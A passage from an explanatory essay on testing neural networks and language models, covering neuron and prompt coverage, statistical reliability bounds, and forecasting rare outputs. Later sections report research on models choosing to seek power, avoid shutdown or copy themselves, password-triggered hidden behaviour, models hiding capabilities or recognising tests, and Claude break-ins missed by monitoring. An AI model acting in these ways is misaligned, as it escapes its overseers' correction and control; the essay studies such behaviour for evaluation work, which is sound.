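At a threshold of 0, picture A covers neurons 1, 2, 4 and 6, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Picture B adds neuron 3, which raises coverage to 83%. At a threshold of 0.75, picture A covers only neuron 1 (17%), and both pictures together cover two neurons (33%).

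The threshold matters just as much in real networks. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured the coverage of ordinary test pictures on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75. Nothing about a network determines the right threshold, so a claim that tests covered 80% of the neurons means little without the threshold used.

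The comparison with code is partly sound at a threshold of 0. A neuron whose output is zero has no influence on later layers, so if it stays at zero in every test, its effect remains untested. The comparison is weaker for neurons that do respond, because a neuron in a language model typically takes part in many unrelated functions, and one test may activate it in one of them and leave the others untested. Pei and colleagues argued instead that each neuron tends to learn its own set of rules.

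### Do tests with higher coverage find more failures?

DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until one of them disagrees with the rest. The disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new picture. The search also tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. It maximises

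$$\sum_{k\ne j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to the original answer c, j is the network that the search is trying to separate from the others, and f_n(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims.

The tool found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly turned left when shown a picture of a road, but turned right, towards a guard rail, when shown a slightly darker version. The search for disagreements seems to explain most of the tool's success. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage aim raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements, in one run from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues still saw a benefit, because the altered pictures differed more from the originals, and a smaller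 but more varied set of failures may reveal more than many versions of the same one.

Full coverage also turned out to be easy to reach. According to the survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), Sun and colleagues obtained nearly 100% on a digit recogniser with 25 randomly chosen pictures. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), Sekhon and Fleming used a threshold of 0 and needed only two inputs to fully cover LeNet-1, a very small network. They then found many more failures after coverage had reached 100%. Coverage also depends on the threshold. At 0.75, the entire standard test of 10,000 pictures looked inadequate, reaching only 57.7% on Pei and colleagues' version of LeNet-1.

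Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage helps find failures. They built 2,095 test suites by altering pictures with two standard methods for making adversarial examples, adding a term to each method that spreads activity more evenly across neurons. They then correlated each suite's coverage with the share of its pictures that fooled the network, for every combination of eight networks, two methods and four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative, though many of those were weak. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural.

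Part of the negative result may come from the method. A search that has to spread activity evenly as well as fool the network will usually be worse at fooling it, and the average success rate did fall from 65% to 35% as the researchers gave even activity more weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a target than against using it to judge existing tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn mainly against making neuron coverage *the* objective, and do not call it useless.

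Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, found a flaw in earlier evidence that coverage detects errors. Researchers had seen coverage rise when they added adversarial examples to a test set, but this also increased the number of pictures in the set. For one image recogniser, 5,000 ordinary pictures gave a coverage of 58.53% on a finer version of the measure. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures raised it to 64.50%.

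When Chen, Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size, coverage measures based on neurons generally did not have even a moderate positive correlation with the share of errors. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that higher coverage also did little to predict how well a network resisted being fooled. The study trained 25 networks, retrained each separately with three kinds of adversarial example, and compared all 100 versions. Its results give developers little reason to expect that retraining a network on high-coverage tests will make it harder to fool.

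These studies mainly concerned image recognisers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made small changes to them. A changed text counted as noise if the model's answer stayed right, as when "How" became "Htow", and as an error if the answer became wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne".

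Both kinds of text raised coverage by almost the same amount. One measure counts the neurons whose output exceeds the highest value seen in training. In models of the same general type as Llama, noise raised this measure by 21.8 percentage points and errors raised it by 22.6. Across all the measures, errors added only 0.32% more than noise (0.28% by another calculation in the same paper). A tester who saw coverage rise would learn that the new texts were unfamiliar to the model, but hardly anything about whether it had handled them correctly.

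Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. On classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. It also reflected how evenly a set represented the possible answers in 30 of 33. Coverage could therefore help a team that can label only a few hundred texts choose ones that differ from one another.

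Coverage also helped a little in generating tests. Of 10,000 randomly altered texts, 1,589 made a model answer wrongly. When the search kept texts that raised any of three coverage measures and altered those further, the number rose to 2,045, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but the counts in its results match the higher figure.) A search using only the simplest measure found just 15 more failures than random changes did.

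Nearly all this research uses adversarial examples as the failures to study, because researchers can make them in large numbers. Coverage might be more closely related to other failures, such as those on rare kinds of input, but these studies did not test that separately.

### Newer criteria and other replies

Many researchers have responded by making the measure harder to satisfy. Sun and colleagues adapted the aviation standard to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two test inputs cover a pair if the earlier neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron also switches. On ten small digit recognisers, their search covered 86.7% to 100% of the pairs, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the tests it produced were adversarial examples. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes criteria of this kind as more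 likely to be used to certify safety-critical systems.

Sekhon and Fleming based their new coverage criterion on groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. Across three digit recognisers, ten random inputs achieved 30.5% neuron coverage but only 8.9% coverage by the new criterion. With 550 inputs from a guided search, the figures were 98.5% and 31%. Of those 550 inputs, 483 produced failures, but the search again targeted disagreements between networks, so the result does not show that the new criterion was responsible.

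A stricter criterion avoids reaching 100% after two pictures, but it can become impossible to satisfy. The strictest version would require a test for every pattern of active and inactive neurons. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons by Pei and colleagues' count, so it could have up to 2⁵² patterns, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Sun and colleagues call this approach computationally intractable.

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes other criteria that treat a whole layer's outputs together or follow paths through several layers. Ren and colleagues included two recent ones in their tests of language models:

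- A layer-based criterion measures how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together. It did not reliably distinguish errors from noise. Adding similar texts could even lower it, and a version designed to prevent this depended on the order in which the texts arrived.
- A causal criterion estimates how many of the connections between neurons the tests have shown to have an effect. Errors raised it more than noise did in all three types of model, and the differences were statistically significant. They were also tiny, between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points.

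Coverage can also be defined by comparison with the training data instead of by counting parts of the network. Surprise coverage measures how much the network's internal activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training data, divides the range of differences into sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. In Chen, Yan and colleagues' study, one version correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial examples for more than half of the nine combinations of network and data. But the results depended heavily on the settings. Lowering the upper limit of the range changed one correlation from 0.91 to −0.21, and the researchers found no guidance on where to set that limit.

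Defenders can also object that critics hold neuron coverage to a standard that code coverage does not meet. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite Inozemtseva and colleagues, who found a similar lack of correlation between code coverage and defect detection. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who rejects neuron coverage on correlations alone. But programmers have another reason to measure code coverage, because they can see from an unexecuted line exactly which code to test next and usually which input will reach it. An inactive neuron seldom has a meaning that a tester could turn into a new test.

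### Coverage of situations

Testers can also ignore the inside of the network and list the situations it should handle. They choose some factors, such as weather and time of day, give each factor a few values, and check which combinations the tests include. For a pedestrian detector with three factors, four tests are enough to include every *pair* of values:

| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
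| 1 | day | dry | adult |
| 2 | day | wet | child |
| 3 | night | dry | child |
| 4 | night | wet | adult |

A detector that misses children on wet nights would pass all four tests. It handles children at night, children on wet roads and wet roads at night, and fails only when all three conditions occur together. Covering every triple would catch this failure but would require all eight combinations.

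In general, if there are k factors with v values each, the number of different combinations of t values, each from a different factor, is

$$\binom{k}{t}\,v^t$$

With four values per factor, the numbers grow like this:

| Factors | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four | Complete combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 640 | 1,280 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 720 | 7,680 | 53,760 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 3,040 | 72,960 | 1,240,320 | about 1.1 trillion |

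A single test of ten factors covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen tests are enough to cover all 720. This makes the method practical for ordinary software, where Sekhon and Fleming note data suggesting that nearly all failures involve only a few factors. It is less clear that this is true of networks, since an adversarial example can depend on small changes to thousands of pixels. Researchers have also applied the method to neurons, treating each as either "on" or "off". A layer of 4,096 neurons, the width of Llama 3 8B, has about 34 million pairs of states and 92 billion triples. Ren and colleagues left this criterion out of their study because the computation it requires grows too fast.

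One test per combination also shows less about a network than about ordinary code. A programmer can often see from the code that a program treats all dates in March alike, so one March date can stand for the rest, but nobody can see from a network's parameters that it treats all children on wet nights alike. The network may recognise the child in the test picture and miss another child in a different coat.

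The coverage figure also depends on how the conditions are listed. Suppose a team tests all eight combinations of light, road and pedestrian, and reports 100% coverage. A colleague then notices that rain caused all the wet roads in the tests, and replaces "wet" with "rain", "snow" and "ice". There are now 16 combinations, of which the tests include eight, so coverage falls to 50% although neither the detector nor the tests have changed. Counts of driving scenarios under ISO 21448 have the same problem. Pei and colleagues doubted that the usual methods, collecting road data and running unguided simulations, could cover more than a tiny fraction of the unusual cases.

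A missing factor does more harm than a coarse one because the coverage figure doesn't reveal the omission. Few testers would have listed a picture's file format as a factor, yet Ford and colleagues' image recogniser did far worse on noisy photographs saved as JPEG files. Any list of American driving scenarios should include a school bus with its stop arm out, but it is much easier to overlook the case where the car asks a remote assistant about the bus and gets the wrong answer, as happened to a Waymo car in Austin.

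### Coverage of prompts

A language model accepts far more kinds of input than a pedestrian detector, but some prompts contain a list of requirements to test. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) considers prompts that ask a model to write a program. Prompt coverage is the share of the requirements in such a prompt that the program's tests check.

In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose the model omits the last requirement. Two tests with n smaller than m run every statement of the faulty program and pass. A third test, with n = 7 and m = 5, would expose the mistake but look redundant by statement coverage, because the missing rule has no code to run. Under prompt coverage, the last requirement remains uncovered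 until someone adds that test.

To match tests with requirements automatically, Tambon and colleagues give another language model the prompt and a test, and ask whether the test follows from the prompt. They calculate H, which is higher the less probable the model considers a "yes". They then make the model give more weight to the words of one requirement, Rᵢ, and calculate H again. The test covers that requirement if

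$$H(\text{test}\mid \text{prompt, with } R_i \text{ emphasised})-H(\text{test}\mid\text{prompt})<\tau$$

where the threshold τ is zero or slightly negative. The idea is that emphasising a relevant requirement makes "yes" more probable, while emphasising an irrelevant one distracts the model.

On two collections of programming problems, tests written to raise prompt coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests written to raise code coverage. The list of requirements omits any that the user forgot to mention, and the model that does the matching may misread the prompt. Still, this is much stronger evidence of a link between coverage and failures than anyone has produced for neuron coverage, probably because the list consists of things that somebody wanted.

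Prompt coverage measures how well tests check a program that a model has written, not how much of a chatbot's possible input testers have tried. There is no obvious list of those inputs to measure against. Developers could adapt the idea by listing the rules they want a chatbot to follow and checking that each has a test. This would have shown OpenAI that no launch test for GPT-4o covered its rule against sycophancy. But the rule would have counted as covered after a single conversation in which the model honestly criticized a poem, even if the same model encouraged an angry user to act on impulse.

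## How much can testing show about failures that have not yet appeared?

Measuring coverage requires a list of what to cover, and nobody has a good list of what people might type into a chatbot. Statistical testing doesn't need one. The tester draws inputs at random, with the frequencies they have in real use, and counts how often the system fails. The count doesn't show what the flaws are or where they lie, but because it doesn't depend on that information, the method works equally well for discrete defects and for weaknesses that only certain contexts trigger.

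### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a system fails on a random use with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so a clean run is evidence against a large p. By convention, testers look for the p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

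The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. After n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains the technical meaning of "confidence" here. 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

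| Clean tests | Failure rate is below | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. A test set of 3,000 prompts is already large by the field's standards. Test sets for language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the models in use answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). To show that a billion uses would produce no more than one failure on average, a developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure.

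A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n. One failure in 3,000 tests is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1.6 in 1,000.

The rule assumes that test inputs occur with the same frequencies as real ones, because a failure rate depends on how often each input occurs. It also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only a share s of them, a test reveals a failure with probability sp, and the limit becomes 3/(sn). With a judge that catches one failure in ten, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 3,000 tests with no reported failures. This matters for long conversations and agents' work records, which people mostly leave to other models to check. For example, Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude missed one of the four known cases.

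### Limits that engineers found in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some flight software could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm this by running the software. A system that just meets the requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

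One might hope to do better by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. Engineers call such an extrapolation a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell as programmers removed bugs:

| Bugs removed | Probability of failure per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
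| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

On the line they fitted to these figures, each repair divides the failure rate by about four. If the software processes ten inputs a second, the requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, which the program would reach after 23 repairs. But a bug has to cause a failure before anyone can remove it. The 23rd would do so about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

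This calculation treats every flaw as a discrete defect and every repair as perfect. Even with these favorable assumptions, the remaining bugs are too rare to find. A network's developers also cannot count on a steady decline like the one in the table, because retraining can introduce new errors while it removes old ones.

Butler and Finelli found one case in which enough testing is feasible. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, they can test enough inputs in 16 days. But users of a popular chatbot supply inputs faster than its testers can.

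Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), where, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they also considered arguments from redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining different kinds of evidence supported stronger claims than any one kind did, but for some real systems those claims still fell several orders of magnitude short of what was required. They wanted engineers to say so openly. A regulator could then refuse the system, or accept it with a less demanding requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk.

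Other writers credited the pair with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The two replied in 2011 that they had never set one, and that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the simulator, and the program that judged its results, could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

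### Miles without a fatality

Self-driving cars have a less extreme target. In the United States about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a fatality, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). The figure follows from the same rule, with the more exact rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

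$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million}$$

RAND calculated that 100 cars, a larger fleet than any it knew of in 2016, would need to drive day and night for more than 12 years. The same driving would take 10,000 cars only six weeks.

Driving that distance is now feasible. Zhao and colleagues note that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, and in July 2025 the company announced that it had passed 100 million miles without a human driver. At RAND's pace, the 2,895 Waymo cars in this year's school-bus query would cover 275 million miles in about five months. In practice it would take longer, because the taxis stop to charge and wait for passengers.

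Driving that many miles would show that the cars are as safe as human drivers only if nobody died. Showing that they are 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles by RAND's method. The cars could also have a good average record over all driving and still do badly in one situation, such as approaching a stopped school bus. And the software changes during the test. For example, miles driven before the release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall were weaker evidence about the cars after that release.

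### What prior knowledge adds

The 3/n rule leaves out everything engineers know about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, rather than a complete prior distribution. An example is "I am 90% confident that these cars are 100 times safer than human drivers". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

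Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's problem. Let ε be the rate the engineers aimed for, p the rate they have to demonstrate, and θ the assessor's confidence that they achieved ε. When there are no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. The chance of n clean miles is about e^(−nε) in one case and e^(−np) in the other, so the odds that the car is safe enough become

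$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{\,n(p-\varepsilon)}$$

For 95% confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1. If θ is 0.9, they start at 9 to 1 and the miles need only roughly double them, but if θ is 0.1, they start at 1 to 9 and the miles must increase them 171-fold.

| Confidence beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than humans | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| RAND's method, which uses no prior | 275 million |
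| 10% | 476 million |

So strong prior knowledge can replace three-quarters of the driving. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers cannot yet gain such confidence in a learned model by proving its design correct. They suggest relying on a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. Engineers could check this subsystem by conventional means, and it might not use machine learning at all. Most of the confidence would then concern the subsystem instead of the neural network.

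The same method shows how much old evidence still counts after an update. Suppose that version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for 95% confidence that it meets its target. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. B can need more miles than A did from scratch because the assessor had a strong reason to think A would meet its target, but knows only that B is probably no worse than A. Developers who often retrain a network will rarely be able to claim 99% certainty that the new version is no worse.

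The number of clean tests needed to support a reliability claim can depend heavily on details of the prior. A common choice, the uniform prior, treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, after n clean tests, the probability that the next m uses will all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so 4,602 clean tests are enough to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will succeed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only what the uniform prior implies about three broad ranges of failure rate and assumed the worst case consistent with it. The same claim then required 46,861 clean tests. Across similar claims and ranges, the number was between about 39,000 and 52,000.

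After one failure, it can be impossible to restore the claim with any number of clean tests. In that example, the ranges of failure rate were below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. If the middle range extended to 1 in 1,000 instead, a single failure would make the claim impossible to restore. In the worst case, all the assessor's belief in the lowest range is belief in a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure refutes. Further testing can then establish a rate of 1 in 1,000 at best, and a system with that rate has only a 95.5% chance of handling 46 uses correctly.

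Poor records can hide this problem by leaving out the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The assessor has assumed only that the total failure rate cannot be below some tiny value. If the log records one failure without its type, a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence, but if it records a false alarm, no number of successes is enough. This is because the assumption allows that a good monitor might fail only by missing dangers, and such a monitor could not have raised a false alarm. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, even one in a million billion, again needs only a finite number of successes.

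### How common are failures of unseen kinds?

A failure rate counts all kinds of failure together, but developers may also want to know how many future failures will be of kinds that nobody has seen. Ecologists ask the same question about species, and in 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed using their methods in software testing, with kinds of program behaviour in place of species. The central tool is an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

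Suppose that a random test shows failures of kind i with probability pᵢ. The chance that this kind is absent from n tests and then appears in the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives U, the probability that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. Now consider f₁, the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the n tests. Its expected value, divided by n, is almost the same sum:

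$$U=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad U\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The team can therefore use the kinds of failure it has seen only once to estimate how often unseen kinds will occur. Suppose it reviews 10,000 random conversations and finds 60 failures of 20 kinds, including 12 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. Since the overall failure rate is 0.6%, about a fifth of future failures will be of kinds missing from the team's list, which would be 1.2 million failures in a billion conversations. Feldman's model of rare pictures shows the same pattern. The share of training examples that were the only ones of their kind about equalled the share of new inputs that were of unseen kinds.

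The estimate does not measure how many unseen kinds of failure there are. The 0.12% could consist of one kind or a hundred thousand, and any of them could be harmless or disastrous. Like a count of driving scenarios, the estimate depends on how finely people divide the kinds. A team that splits "flattery" into several kinds will get a higher estimate from the same conversations. If no kind occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but by the 3/n rule unseen failures could still have a total rate of up to 3 in 10,000.

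The inputs also have to be a random sample. Automated auditing tools such as Petri steer conversations towards likely failures, so they may find more kinds of failure than random sampling would. But the number of kinds found exactly once then no longer estimates what users will meet.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Testers lose information if they record only whether each answer was good or bad. A prompt with a one in a thousand chance of producing a dangerous answer will probably pass a single test, and so will a prompt with a one in a trillion chance. Jones and colleagues instead measure each prompt's chance of producing such an answer, called its elicitation probability, from the model's own probabilities or by sampling many answers. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among many more prompts.

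They convert each probability p to a score, which rises as p rises:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, shows that many distributions have tails of only a few shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of S is close to a straight line for high scores:

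$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

Here a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

$$-\ln n = a\,Q(n)+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

The paper prints −b in the last expression, apparently by mistake, since that version does not return the points to which the line was fitted. Converting the score back into a probability gives

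$$-\ln p(n)=e^{-Q(n)}=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

As 1/a is negative, −ln p(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. That makes the forecast easy to work out by hand. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.001. Then −ln p goes from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies that factor again:

| Worst prompt in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
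|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.0056 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 (forecast) |

Repeating the tenfold rise would have given 0.01, then 0.1, and then certainty at a million prompts. The straight line in ψ avoids this because p can approach 1 but never pass it. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores in the test, not to two points.

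The worst prompt isn't the only danger. If every user gets one answer, the probability of at least one bad answer is

$$1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.0001 probability of producing the behaviour, the probability that at least one does is above 99.99%. The experiments confirmed that this total risk can be high even when no single prompt reliably produces the behaviour.

### How well the forecasts did

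One experiment by Jones and colleagues examined ordinary use, without an attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts that set up a model as an assistant in fields such as sales, medicine and business, with various personalities. Under each prompt, the same model answered multiple-choice questions in which one of two actions was misaligned: seeking power, avoiding being switched off, or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned action. The team used 100 to 1,000 system prompts as the test and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method used only the highest scores, while the baseline fitted a bell curve to all of them.

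| Quantity forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| The same, only where no test prompt had exceeded 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | a factor of about 11 | a factor of more than 10,000 |

The second row matters most to a developer because it covers the cases in which the test had found nothing wrong. The advantage over the baseline was modest in those cases. The third row shows a much larger gap. If a curve fitted to typical prompts is slightly wrong at the extremes, its estimate of the number of bad prompts can be off by orders of magnitude.

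The other main experiment used prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team forecast the highest probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 for the baseline. The forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe.

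Jones and colleagues list several limits. The forecast uses only ten scores, so it varies with the particular test prompts. The team kept its longest forecasts to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test so that it could check them against actual results. A real deployment would involve millions or billions of prompts, and nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it is free to act.

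Above all, the method requires the test prompts and later prompts to come from the same distribution. It accounts for a larger number of prompts, but not for a change in the kind of prompts. Attackers change their prompts once they see what fails, and people find new uses for models as the models improve. Jones and colleagues hope that past prompts will often represent future ones, and suggest updating the forecast as new prompts come in.

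Extrapolation also assumes that the worst prompts strongly trigger something that ordinary prompts trigger weakly, which bears on whether flaws are discrete. This assumption fails for the bug in Bloch's binary search, which never appears on short lists, however many a tester tries. A language model gives some probability to almost any answer, so many of its failures probably do grow by degrees. The successful forecasts are evidence that the failures Jones and colleagues studied grow this way. But their prompts were unusually uniform, because one model wrote them all from a few instructions. A behaviour that depends on a rare trigger, such as the password in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, could be absent from the ten highest scores and still appear in use.

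### Calculating very small probabilities

Extrapolation is unnecessary if one can calculate the small probability from the model itself. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, consider how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property a program can check, given a distribution of inputs. An estimate from n random samples is almost always zero when the probability is far below 1/n, so sampling cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. They studied a simple case, the probability that a small language model's top choice for the next token is one particular token.

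One of their approaches, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much more often the search finds them than ordinary use would. If an input occurs once in a billion times in ordinary use and once in a hundred in the search, it counts as one ten-millionth of a hit. Another approach records the network's last internal state before it picks a token, for a set of ordinary inputs. It splits each state into the part that favours the token and the remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial states.

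*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes weaknesses in both the search and the recombination method. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input that works, and the estimate is zero. The recombination method treats the two parts as independent when they aren't, and mostly overestimates the probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, varies them slightly, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the states pass each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹.

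They tested it on networks with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the recombination method on two of the networks and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Which method is better therefore depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse.

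These methods can estimate probabilities far below what a test set could measure, but only for tiny models and events as simple as one token. An event such as "the model helps somebody make chlorine gas" covers many different sentences, and a program cannot easily check for all of them. The methods also need a stated input distribution, which nobody has for the public's use of a chatbot.

### A risk report and its reviewers

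Anthropic had to draw conclusions from evidence of this sort in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). One section concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions where this could do great harm. Part of that danger involves models that hide what they can do, which is a different problem from an ordinary flaw. But Anthropic also discusses severe misalignment that nobody knows about. It thinks *pervasive* misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely. For *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in some settings, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low.

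The 3/n rule suggests why the second claim is harder to support. A few thousand random tests will almost certainly reveal a tendency that shows in one conversation in a hundred, but probably not one that needs a setting found in one conversation in ten million. The limitations Anthropic lists for its analysis include that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The latter would mean test inputs differ from real ones in a way that affects the answers.

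Anthropic combined its tests with arguments from experience with its earlier models, from experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and from the training its current models had received. Littlewood and Strigini considered the same kind of combination in 1993. Anthropic's overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

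In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited capability does not depend on knowing how often a model misbehaves, but it weakens as models become more capable.

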